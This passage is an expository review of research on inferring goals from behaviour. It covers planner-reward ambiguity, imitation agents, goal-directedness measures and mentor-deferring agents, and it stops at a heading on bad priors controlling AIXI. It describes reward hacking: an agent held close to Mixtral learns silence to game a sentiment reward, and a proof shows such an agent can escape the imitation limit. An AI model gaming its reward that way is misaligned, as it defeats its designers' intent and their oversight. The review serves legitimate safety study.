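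Real people depart further from the usual planners. There is extensive evidence that they discount hyperbolically, which makes them especially impatient about short delays, and that they are sensitive to risk. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong planner can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate one reduces them. Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic. But to apply Skalse and Abate's exact conditions for a tolerable error, an observer has to know how the person departs from the planner, and behaviour alone does not provide that information.

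Learning the planner from data, as in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, has significant practical difficulties of its own. An observer who only wants to copy a person can avoid the problem, because the inferred preferences don't have to be the person's real ones as long as they help with the copying.

### Imitation without a goal

In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) goes further and proposes a universal agent with no built-in goal. Each of its hypotheses is a program that generates a complete record of interaction, both the agent's actions and the world's responses. The agent predicts what comes next in the record, and when the next entry is its own action, it samples an action from its predictions and carries it out.

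The agent must not treat its own actions as evidence. After k cycles, the weight of program p is

w(p | history) ∝ w(p) × ν_p(o₁ | a₁) × … × ν_p(o_k | everything up to a_k),

where ν_p gives the program's probabilities, a stands for an action and o for the world's response. The formula leaves out the probabilities that p gave to the actions. To see why, suppose the agent gives equal weight to two programs that predict the same responses from the world. One says to turn left nine times in ten, and the other says to turn right nine times in ten. If the agent happens to turn left and counts this as evidence, the first program's weight rises to 90 per cent, although the agent has learned nothing about the world.

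The agent therefore has to learn what to do from records of what others did. Imagine a long account of the person in the corridor in which, at every turn, a coin decides whether the agent sees the person's move or has to supply it. The correct answer is the move the person would have made. Ortega measures the agent's error at each blank by the relative entropy between the person's probabilities and the agent's own, and proves that the expected total error is at most

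r × ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the program that generates the account, and r is an upper limit on the odds that the agent has to supply a move. If the person never acts at random, this is also a limit on the expected number of wrong moves. For a program with a weight of 2^−12 and a fair coin, it is about 8.3. If the agent has to supply nine moves out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1 and the limit is about 75.

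The proof first uses dominance to limit the agent's total error on the moves it sees, as in Solomonoff induction. Then, because the coin is independent of what the person would have done, the moves the agent has to supply are no harder on average than the ones it sees, after adjusting the total error for the coin's odds.

The result fails if the coin is not independent in this way, for instance if the account tends to include the person's easy decisions and omit the difficult ones. It can also fail if the agent can tell in advance when it will have to act, because what it learned from watching may not apply then. No computable agent can achieve the full guarantee, for the same reason that no computable predictor matches M.

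The hypotheses cover actions and responses together, which may also be a problem. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) cites a result by Wyeth and Hutter that a universal distribution over such joint histories may predict the world's responses less reliably than one over environments alone. Ortega's construction seems to avoid this because it uses a narrower class of hypotheses and doesn't count the agent's own actions as evidence.

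In this scheme a reward is one kind of observation, alongside demonstrations, instructions and feedback, and the agent may ignore it. An agent can learn to maximise reward if the record contains that pattern, and it can learn other patterns for other situations, such as following a rule or apologising. Ortega proves that the guarantee still holds when a different rule applies to each class of situation, so the observer need not assume that a single goal explains everything a person does. He does not claim that the agent is safe or that it maximises reward.

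### A committee with no single goal

A group of people may have no single goal. In an online exchange, a defender of imitation asked Kosoy which utility function an observer should infer for a committee, given that the right answer seems to be some bargain among its members. Kosoy replied that the committee acts as if it maximises a weighted average of its members' utility functions, provided they cooperate well enough that no alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off.

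Suppose two members value a trip to the coffee room at 1 and 0, pacing at 0 and 1, and a walk outdoors at 0.7 each. If they choose the walk, it maximises any weighted average of their values that gives the first member between 30 and 70 per cent of the weight, and an observer cannot tell where in that range the weight lies. If a café then opens that they value at 1 and 0.5, the average favours it over the walk only if the first member has more than 40 per cent of the weight. Kosoy conceded a related point, that a bargain struck over the present options does not extend straightforwardly to a larger set.

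Real committees often do worse than this. If the two members argue until it is too late to go anywhere, and each values that outcome at 0.2, no weighted average explains the result, because both would have preferred the walk. A committee of three that votes on one pair of options at a time can prefer coffee to pacing, pacing to the walk, and the walk to coffee. The defender of imitation therefore objected that Kosoy was assuming away the difficulty. The alternative was to predict what the members would decide after deliberating for a very long time, without needing a theory of what they want.

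Kosoy thought that inferring a goal could also recover the results of deliberation. In one example, a patient who believes in homeopathy learns that a controlled trial has favoured conventional medicine. The patient takes the homeopathic pill if there is no time to think, but the conventional one if there is time to work out that the trial is relevant. If the observer treats the first choice as a result of limited thinking, a wish for whichever pill works explains both choices. Kosoy later accepted that predicted deliberation might be a viable way to define preferences over actions, but doubted that any AI could feasibly use a definition that required such an enormous calculation. The defender agreed that no known technique could implement it, and expected Kosoy's own calculation to be far too complex for actual humans.

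Deliberation matters to imitation because a plain imitator copies a person's mistakes, including the turn in room 3. An imitator of the person after an afternoon's thought might go straight to the coffee, if the person would have noticed the mistake. An imitator has no basis for improving on what the person could work out, because it has no standard for ranking actions.

### Adding a reward to an imitator

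One way to improve on the person is to train an agent to maximise a reward while limiting how far it departs from an imitator, as developers of language models commonly do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this limit may offer little protection when the imitator uses Solomonoff's prior and the reward differs even slightly from what the designers want.

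The limit applies to the relative entropy between the agent's policy and the imitator's over the agent's whole life. An agent that is certain to take an action to which the imitator gives a probability of 1/1,024 uses up 10 bits. Cohen and colleagues show that once something unprecedented has happened, the agent can get almost as much reward as possible for a total of at most

K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits.

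Here U is the agent's utility function, E is a description of the unprecedented event, v is the amount of value the agent aims to exceed, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and d is a small constant.

The proof pairs each hypothesis about the person with a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts that the person will pursue reward by any means. If the twin's description is 40 bits longer, its weight is at least 2^−40 times the original's. No observation made before E can change this ratio. The imitator must therefore give the reward-seeking policy a probability of at least 2^−40, even if the person would never behave that way. An imitator acting alone would almost never follow that policy, but an agent that gains from it can incur the 40-bit penalty once and follow it for the rest of its life.

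More data about the person hardly helps. It can help only by making unprecedented events take longer to describe, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the mechanism, using the language model Mixtral as the imitator. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded, and limited its total departure from Mixtral to 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once the silence had begun, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing it used up very little of the limit. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral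 above the agent with the larger limit 89 per cent of the time.

The agent thus used its allowance to switch to a simple pattern, as in the proof. The experiment did not test whether high-reward policies are simple in general, because silence would have been simple whatever the reward was. It also involved a harmless quirk in a weak agent, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for how large the danger is.

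Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns, and gives the remaining probability to asking the person for help. If one hypothesis gives left 0.9 and right 0.1, and another gives left 0.7 and right 0.3, the imitator goes left with probability 0.7, right with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.2. As long as the true description of the person is among the leading hypotheses, an agent that stays within a given distance of this imitator also stays within that distance of the person. The requests for help become rare over time. But nobody yet knows how to approximate such an imitator efficiently enough for practical use, and Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping an agent close to the imitator would also hold it back if it could do much better than people.

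Later work has tried building caution into the reward estimates themselves. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes language models trained on deliberately pessimistic estimates. These models did better without a limit on how far they could depart from the original model, while models trained on ordinary estimates did much worse without that limit.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a universal agent that receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. If L is 99 and the agent otherwise expects a reward of 1 at every step, this happens once it sees a 2 per cent chance of getting −99 at every step from then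 on. The agent also follows a mentor at increasingly rare random times to learn what the mentors know.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually matches or outdoes its best mentor almost all the time. They also prove that, when the agent acts on its own, it does not cause any event with a short, checkable description before a mentor has caused it. Unlike a pure imitator, it can improve on the people it learns from, but somebody has to supply the reward that measures the improvement.

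Both guarantees assume an ideal predictor. Suwandi shows that for an approximate one, the extra prediction error in an environment μ can grow in proportion to κη2^K(μ), where η is the predictor's average shortfall from the ideal in training and κ measures how much more often the agent reaches some situation than the training policy did. If η is a millionth of a bit, κ is 10 and K(μ) is 20 bits, this product is about 10. Suwandi also derives a cautious threshold at which an approximate agent calls its mentor whenever the ideal one would. But even an agent that calls its mentor at exactly the same moments as the ideal one can cause an event that the ideal agent would have avoided.

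## Whether counting computing time rescues the inference

The degenerate pairs get their weight from being short, but one of them looks slow. In the greedy pair, the planner calculates a reward for every available action, and the reward function calculates each reward by running the person's policy and checking whether the action matches. The policy therefore runs once for each available action, although a single run would be enough. A prior that penalises running time as well as length, as S_Fast and S_Kt do, might remove such explanations and leave the sensible ones.

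Armstrong and Mindermann examine this hope in an appendix, using two measures of the complexity of a planner-reward pair:

Kt(p, R) = min [l(α_p) + l(α_R) + log₂ t]

KT(p, R) = min [l(α_p) + l(α_R) + t]

Here α_p and α_R are programs for the planner and the reward function, l is a program's length in bits, and t is the time it takes to run the planner's program on the reward function's program. The minimum is over all programs for the pair. Kt adds one bit for each doubling of the running time, while KT adds one bit for every step. A million steps therefore add about 20 bits under Kt and a million bits under KT.

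### Why the degenerate pairs survive

They state in Proposition 10 that neither measure solves the problem. The indifferent planner ignores its reward function and runs the policy once, so the pair scores only slightly higher than the policy on either measure. As before, no compatible pair can score much lower than the policy it produces, so the indifferent pair is still among the lowest-scoring.

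To save computing time with the greedy pair, Armstrong and Mindermann write its reward function as a recognisable wrapper around the policy's program. They then modify the greedy planner to check the reward function's program for this wrapper. If the planner finds it, it extracts the policy, runs it once and outputs the result. Otherwise, it compares all the actions as usual. The modified planner always chooses the same action as the original, but it skips the comparison for this reward function. The same method works for the anti-greedy pair.

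This part of the result requires planners that can read the reward function's source code, whereas elsewhere in the paper a planner receives only the function. Someone could reasonably reject this change as a technicality, but rejecting it makes little difference under Kt. Without access to the source code, the greedy pair's complexity rises by the logarithm of the number of actions, which is one bit for two actions and about ten for a thousand. The change matters more under KT, where running a slow policy a thousand times could add an enormous number of bits.

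### Running times in the corridor and the building

We can use the earlier code lengths to see how a time penalty affects each explanation. Suppose that in the corridor, looking up a move in a table takes 8 steps (2^3) and planning a route to the coffee takes 128 (2^7). In the thousand-room building, suppose planning takes 8,192 steps (2^13). The degenerate pairs for that building again contain the same planning program. The greedy and anti-greedy planners run the policy twice if they don't use the source-code trick.

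| Pair | Kt in the corridor | Share | Kt in the building | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 15 + 3 = 18 | 86% | 29 + 13 = 42 | 9% |
| Greedy planner, reward for actual actions | 17 + 4 = 21 | 11% | 31 + 14 = 45 | 1% |
| Anti-greedy planner, negative of that reward | 19 + 4 = 23 | 3% | 33 + 14 = 47 | 0.3% |
| Intended pair | 26 + 7 = 33 | 0.003% | 26 + 13 = 39 | 72% |
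| Negated intended pair | 28 + 7 = 35 | 0.0007% | 28 + 13 = 41 | 18% |

In the corridor the penalty makes things worse. The indifferent pair's lead over the intended pair grows from 2^11 to 2^15, because a table is faster than a planner. The lead of the greedy pair, which determines what a helper does, also grows, from 2^9 to 2^12. In the building the penalty changes little. The intended pair, its negation and the indifferent pair all run the same search, so their relative weights stay the same, and the two greedy pairs lose half their weight.

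Using KT would reverse the result in the building example. The intended pair has a KT of 26 + 8,192 = 8,218 bits. If a table of directions takes 1,000 bits and 1,024 steps to read through, an indifferent planner that uses it has a KT of about 2,027 bits, more than 6,000 below the intended pair. A strict enough penalty on time therefore favours memorised behaviour even where length alone favoured the goal.

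The same thing happens whenever an agent actually thinks for a long time. Suppose a chess player spends twenty minutes searching through millions of positions. Counting computing time heavily penalises an explanation that includes the search, but barely penalises one in which the player has memorised the reply. If the observer also records how long each move takes, the memorised version must store the pauses too, whereas a search would take longer in harder positions anyway. That is a good reason to believe the player is searching, but it does not reveal the player's goal, because a planner that ignores its reward function and runs the same search would pause at the same moments.

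Counting time still has some merit. One critic of Armstrong and Mindermann expects a speed prior to suit a finite mind better than a prior based on length alone, partly because it penalises some very strange explanations. For example, a short program might simulate an entire universe until someone in it writes down the person's policy, then read the policy off. If that took 2^400 steps, the program's Kt would be 400 bits more than its length. Proposition 10 also leaves open whether the intended pair has the lowest Kt, as it does in the building example. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is not among the simplest, but this would need a separate defence for Kt, because they do not mention running time in their arguments about the complexity of human judgement.

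### The same cost in Kosoy's measure

Kosoy's bounded measure of goal-directed intelligence also counts running time, but with the opposite effect. In the earlier board game, whose best moves take 2^100 steps to find, those steps add 100 bits to the Kt complexity of explaining a perfect player as someone who searches for the best move. Under Kosoy's measure, the same steps account for 100 of the 110 bits by which the policy's complexity exceeds the goal's, which makes the goal more credible.

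The two results are compatible because Armstrong and Mindermann consider a prior over complete explanations, each with its own planner, whereas Kosoy sets a threshold for crediting an agent with any goal, using a measure that has no separate term for a planner. For the perfect player, an indifferent planner that contains the search is within a few bits of the intended pair in Kt complexity. Yet Kosoy's measure credits the player with wanting to win, rather than with wanting nothing.

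Someone could therefore accept Proposition 10 and still use Kosoy's measure, but they could not claim that the time penalty alone separated the goal from the errors. Much of that separation comes from Kosoy's decision to count only success, which Armstrong and Mindermann would presumably call a normative assumption.

### Errors as savings of computation

An observer can also account for running time when choosing a prior over planners. *Resource rationality* is the theory that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, so many apparent errors are sensible ways to save them. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this theory could in principle supply the prior over planners that their theorem shows to be missing. The observer would favour planners that would have balanced reward against the resources used in thinking in the environments where our ancestors lived.

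In the corridor, for example, suppose the coffee is worth 1 per moment, rooms 2 and 3 have a pleasant view worth 0.3, and the person looks only one move ahead. From room 1 they go right to reach the view, and from room 2 they go right to keep it. In room 3 they compare the view in room 2 with nothing in room 4, and turn back. In room 4 they see the coffee next door and go right. If they looked two moves ahead, they would continue from room 3 to the coffee. This explains the turn without assuming a fault specific to room 3, and predicts that the person will turn back there on every visit. Under the noisily rational planner, each turn had to be a separate random error.

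It is also fast. If it took 24 bits and 16 steps, its Kt would be 28, compared with 33 for the intended pair. But the indifferent pair, with a Kt of 18, would still be about a thousand times more probable than it.

Assuming that a person plans only a short way ahead also leaves their preferences ambiguous. Someone who looks one move ahead never compares room 2 with the coffee, so the view in room 2 could be worth five times as much as the coffee without changing any of their steps. The greedy planner also looks only one move ahead. The less planning an explanation allows, the more of the behaviour its reward function has to account for, until the explanation is just that the person wants to do whatever they do. A prior that favours planners that need little computation pushes the inference towards such explanations.

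Armstrong and Mindermann also say that working out which biases were worthwhile trade-offs in ancestral environments seems extremely difficult in practice. They add that the approach assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they consider certainly false. By evolution's standard, for example, using contraception would usually be a mistake.

### What limited planners have achieved

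Researchers have nevertheless built limited planners into practical methods, usually without appealing to evolution. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models agents that search for a while, act on a partial plan and then search again. Its method infers their goals accurately in many domains, often with far less computation than earlier methods. Rawat and Rust describe a related method by Hoiles and colleagues, in which acquiring information reduces an agent's utility, and the observer estimates the size of that reduction together with the reward.

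Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both an agent's reward and how long it plans. In their motivating example, an agent prefers an orange star to a blue one, but settles for the blue star when the maze makes the route to the orange one hard to find. Noisy rationality cannot explain the switch if both routes are as long as before, because it models mistakes as depending only on how much reward they lose, not on how hard they are to avoid. To limit the computation, Jacob and colleagues use planners that can stop at any point with an approximate answer, so one long run also gives the results of every shorter run.

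Jacob and colleagues tested the method on five simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits. It predicted 44 per cent of the agents' moves, compared with 20 per cent for noisy rationality, and recovered their planning depths almost perfectly. They therefore suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the inferred rewards. So the agents' goals were harder to recover than their planning depths, even though the agents matched the method's assumptions. On human chess games and a colour-description game, where the players' true computing budgets are unknown, the method did at least as well as noisy rationality.

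Limits on attention can produce behaviour that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning struggles to describe. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who plan using only some of the objects on the road, weighing a better plan against the effort of noticing more. Banerjee and colleagues fitted a standard model to 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice, adjusting the model's randomness, its discount rate and an extra reward for driving on ice. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes failed to reach its destination. Their own method recovered most of the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers, although it did less well on parked cars, which were so dangerous that a habit of ignoring them had little effect. But they gave the method the true reward, so it had to infer only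 the biases.

Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) also have the experimenter set the rewards in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*. They look for the puzzles that best reveal how far ahead a simulated agent plans and how much it remembers, and find that no single puzzle is best for every purpose.

The most direct evidence on people comes from Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. In simulations, 52 people crossed a busy road and 47 overtook cars on a highway. Kim, Jeong and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann and accept that inferring a reward requires an assumption about planning. They assume that the people in each group share one reward but look further ahead in some situations than in others. Their method trains several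 policies on the same reward, each with a different planning depth, and then learns how to mix them in each situation.

On episodes that Kim and colleagues had held back from training, the method's most probable action was the right one 65 per cent of the time for the pedestrians and 72 per cent for the drivers. A standard method, which less realistically assumes unlimited foresight, was right 55 and 63 per cent of the time. Plain imitation, which infers no reward, predicted best, at 69 and 79 per cent. Despite their difference in accuracy, the first two methods inferred similar rewards, with average correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86, nearly as high as those between separate training runs of a single method. The inferred goal may therefore be robust to assumptions about foresight, but the two methods share many other assumptions and nobody knows the participants' true rewards.

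Each of these methods chooses from a small family of planners with a few adjustable limits. None of these families includes an indifferent planner or one that works against its own goals, so the results do not test Proposition 10. They do show that limited computation often explains mistakes better than random noise does.

Kim and colleagues propose checking the inferred planning depth by changing how far ahead people can look, for instance by putting them under time pressure. In the corridor, an observer could instead give the person a minute to think in room 3. Someone who turned back only because they had no time to look further should now go on to the coffee, while someone who wants to pace should still turn back. If the person goes on, that would be good evidence that they want coffee, assuming they are an ordinary planner. But an indifferent planner with the policy "turn left, or go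 right after a minute's thought" would fit the behaviour equally well.

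## Whether behaviour can show that a system has goals at all

The indifferent planner fits anyone's behaviour because it describes a person who wants nothing. Most methods for inferring a reward function assume that there is one, so they would assign a goal even to a falling stone. *Agents and Devices*, by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, treats whether a system has a goal as a separate question and uses Bayes' rule to answer it.

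The paper compares two explanations of the same behaviour. A *device* maps its past inputs and outputs directly to its next output, whereas an *agent* plans towards a goal. Any system fits both descriptions, so the question is which one predicts better for its complexity. Newton's laws explain why a stone's path is a parabola, but saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" is about as short as "keep the room at the set temperature". The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, only reacts to the board when used without search, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of the network's weights.

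### The two mixtures

Let x be the system's inputs and y its outputs. The observer averages over all devices d and, separately, over all goals u:

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u π_u(y | x)

Here d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce the outputs y, π_u(y | x) is the same probability for an agent with goal u, and the w's are prior weights. Each mixture has a prior of one half, so the halves cancel:

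P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x)).

Inverse reinforcement learning supplies π_u, on the assumption that the agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε. The observer does not know ε, and so averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are always two actions and only one is best, a record of T actions, k of them best, has probability

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, k)],

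where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from T. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would now ask which goal is most probable. Orseau and colleagues instead add up the probabilities for all the goals.

### Six paths through a grid

They tested the method on a system moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons, where the only possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows more than 10^14 deterministic devices. The first two columns below show the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture gave to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

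| Path | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device, over 250 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device, over 30 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
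| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route to the blue balloon is much stronger evidence of a goal than the direct route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and the longer path gave more moves on which the goal could be tested. The system that turns at walls seems to want to avoid them, but this goal was not among the four tested. A high posterior shows only that one explanation is more probable than the other. For the random path, the probability of a device was 92 per cent, even though both mixtures predicted the path worse than a fair four-sided die would have (138.6).

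The result for the fifth path depends on the assumption that the agent can switch goals along the way. Orseau and colleagues allow this, with a small penalty in probability, because people often change their minds. Without switching, the agent's figure rises to 92.1, and the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of a device.

### The corridor, move by move

The same method applies to the person who starts in room 1. Here, a device has some fixed probability of going right in each room, and the observer initially considers all values of that probability equally likely. In one version an agent's only possible goal is coffee, while in the other coffee and pacing are equally likely goals. The table shows the probability that the person is an agent after each move.

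| Move | Coffee only | Coffee or pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Right in room 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Right in room 2 | 57% | 57% |
| Left in room 3 | 40% | 57% |
| Right in room 2 | 38% | 60% |
| Left in room 3 | 23% | 62% |
| Right in room 2 | 19% | 65% |
| Left in room 3 | 10% | 67% |

The second move favours an agent because a goal that explains the move in room 1 also predicts the one in room 2, while a device's habits in one room can't be used to predict its move in the next. Turning left in room 3 is a mistake for a coffee-seeker, so it counts against an agent if coffee is the only possible goal. After that, even going right again in room 2 counts slightly against an agent, because a device that went right there before is now more likely to repeat that move than an agent known to make mistakes. If pacing is also a possible goal, the later moves all favour an agent.

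Suppose the observer then puts the person in room 4 and sees them go right. The probability that the person is an agent rises from 10 to 11 per cent in the first version but falls from 67 to 34 per cent in the second, because a pacer should have turned back.

The result also depends on which class of devices is considered. In the second version, the probability that the system is an agent approaches 100 per cent if the pacing continues, because the device mixture estimates each room's probability separately. If a device were instead a fixed table of directions with a single unknown error rate, as the agent has, the odds would level off at two to one in favour of an agent.

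The result also depends on what the observer knows. An observer who didn't know about the coffee would not list it as a goal, and one who wrongly believed it was in room 1 would misjudge which actions were best for reaching it. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their posterior subjective.

### Goals that copy the behaviour

An obvious objection is that every deterministic device is also a perfect agent that wants to do exactly what it does, as in the greedy pair. McGregor and colleagues proved a version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). For every deterministic system, some combination of goal and environment makes its behaviour the only optimal one. For example, the system might lose all chance of success as soon as it does anything else. McGregor and colleagues describe the theorem as a challenge for tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*. They suspect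 that such goals are rarely useful for explaining real agents, but their framework has no way to rank one goal above another.

The grid experiments avoid the problem by allowing only four goals. For the general case, *Agents and Devices* proposes Solomonoff's weights, which give a device or goal described in l bits a weight of 2^−l. A reward for copying a device has to contain the device's description. If the rest of the reward takes 10 bits, the copying goal has about a thousandth of the device's weight and cannot make an agent the better explanation. This seems a good reply to the objection.

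A device is any program that maps inputs to outputs, so a planner together with its goal is also a device. If the planner and its knowledge of the environment take 30 bits to describe, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about a billion to one, however long the observer watches.

The Speed Prior weakens this limit because it penalises a device for the time it spends planning. The agent mixture has no such penalty, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest reducing each goal's weight from 2^−l to 2^−2l, which makes a 20-bit goal about a million times less probable. They offer this as one possible correction, without deriving it, so the balance between agents and devices is partly the observer's choice.

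### Scoring a goal against chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, leave out devices and ask how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than chance does. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))].

The sum covers the system's decisions, a is the action it takes in situation s, and n is the number of available actions. π_β is a version of the noisily rational agent with utility function U, and β represents its competence, as α did earlier. Varying β gives the most random policy for each attainable level of expected utility.

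Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its MEG for cheese is 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Doubling every reward does not change the score, because the best-fitting β halves. β can also be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 as well, and MEG does not distinguish seeking cheese from avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

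If the goal is unknown, the observer takes the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. To exclude goals that copy the behaviour, MacDermott and colleagues let utility depend on states but not on actions. In the corridor, pacing still gets the maximum score, because a reward for being in room 2 or 3 predicts every step from room 1. A table of directions predicts these steps equally well, but the score stays the same because MEG compares the goal's predictions only with chance.

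In one test of MEG, an agent had to reach a goal region in a small grid while wind pushed it towards a cliff. When the region grew from one square to four, MEG for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, although the agent acted optimally in both cases. More policies do well at an easier goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. MEG for the best-fitting reward stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those. In another test, an agent that made a non-optimal choice about one time in ten had an MEG of 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting one. A high score is therefore evidence that some goal predicts the behaviour well, but that goal may not be the one the agent was built to pursue.

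Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a different ratio:

G(π) = P(π | random goal) / P(π | random policy).

The numerator of G is the probability of getting policy π by drawing a reward function at random and then choosing a near-optimal policy for it. The denominator is the probability of getting π by choosing an action at random in every state. Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If it gives a probability q that a policy came from a goal, G is q/(1 − q). They can also draw reward functions that are close to zero in most places, which favours simple goals much as Kosoy's measure does.

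In randomly generated environments with ten states, the classifiers' most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in place, which goal-based policies did less often. But in a simulated taxi task with 500 states, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of a trained policy's actions so that it got stuck in loops, and the classifiers rated it about as goal-directed as before. A classifier with this weakness would be little help in deciding whether someone pacing a corridor has a goal.

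### Ability, effort and what happens inside

A system can fail at a goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing actual performance with what the system could achieve:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of abilities − random return).

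In one study, researchers asked language models to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only roughly, and tested each skill separately to estimate what the models could do. All the models measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then built its towers without doing so. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the study's measure of goal-directedness captures a fairly stable trait.

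The equivalent test for the person in the corridor would be to ask them to walk from room 3 to room 5 and do nothing else. If they can, their usual turn in room 3 is not due to a lack of ability, and they would score low for the goal of getting coffee. The test doesn't measure other goals, though. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model that stops measuring early may have learned in training to keep its answers short.

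Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that any such score measures how well a formal model fits a system and is not an objective property of the system. A mouse running towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, and the observer has to decide how finely to distinguish these goals. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing a second mouse. This is a reasonable objection to treating an MEG score as a fact about the mouse, but it has less force against *Agents and Devices*, which already makes its result relative to an observer.

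Looking inside a system can provide evidence that is missing from its behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points to agents that try only to explore as many paths of action as possible, yet can perform as well as agents that maximise a reward.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines both the behaviour and the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that had to reach a goal square in a grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change the model's performance. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The model may have wanted keys, or it may have been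 following a habit from puzzles in which keys are useful, and its behaviour alone does not show which.

Arghal and colleagues then trained small classifiers to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid showing the model's position and the goal. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. A move that is wrong on the real grid may be right on the model's map, in which case the mistake comes from the model's beliefs and isn't evidence that it lacks the goal.

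## How much depends on the programming language and on where the agent ends

An observer of people has to decide where the person ends. Arghal and colleagues didn't have to make this decision when they compared a language model's moves with its internal map, because they already knew which part of the setup was the model and which was the grid. Anyone who weighs goals by simplicity also has to choose a reference machine on which to measure description length.

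### A machine with a favourite string

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows that a small change to a universal machine can distort its probabilities enormously. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, an ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine could print s when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine skips that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine can still run every program, so it is universal, but it gives s a probability of more than one half.

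This does little lasting harm to prediction. If an observer uses the second machine to predict the person's pacing, ordinary programs are one bit longer, so the 12-bit loop that prints the record takes 13 bits and the limit on the total error rises from 8.3 to 9.0. The observer at first expects the person's moves to follow s, but each move has an even chance of contradicting s, and the first contradiction permanently rules out the program that predicts s. A worse machine could make the loop a million bits longer and raise the limit to about 700,000, but the total error would still be finite even if the record went on forever.

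### How a bad prior can control AIXI

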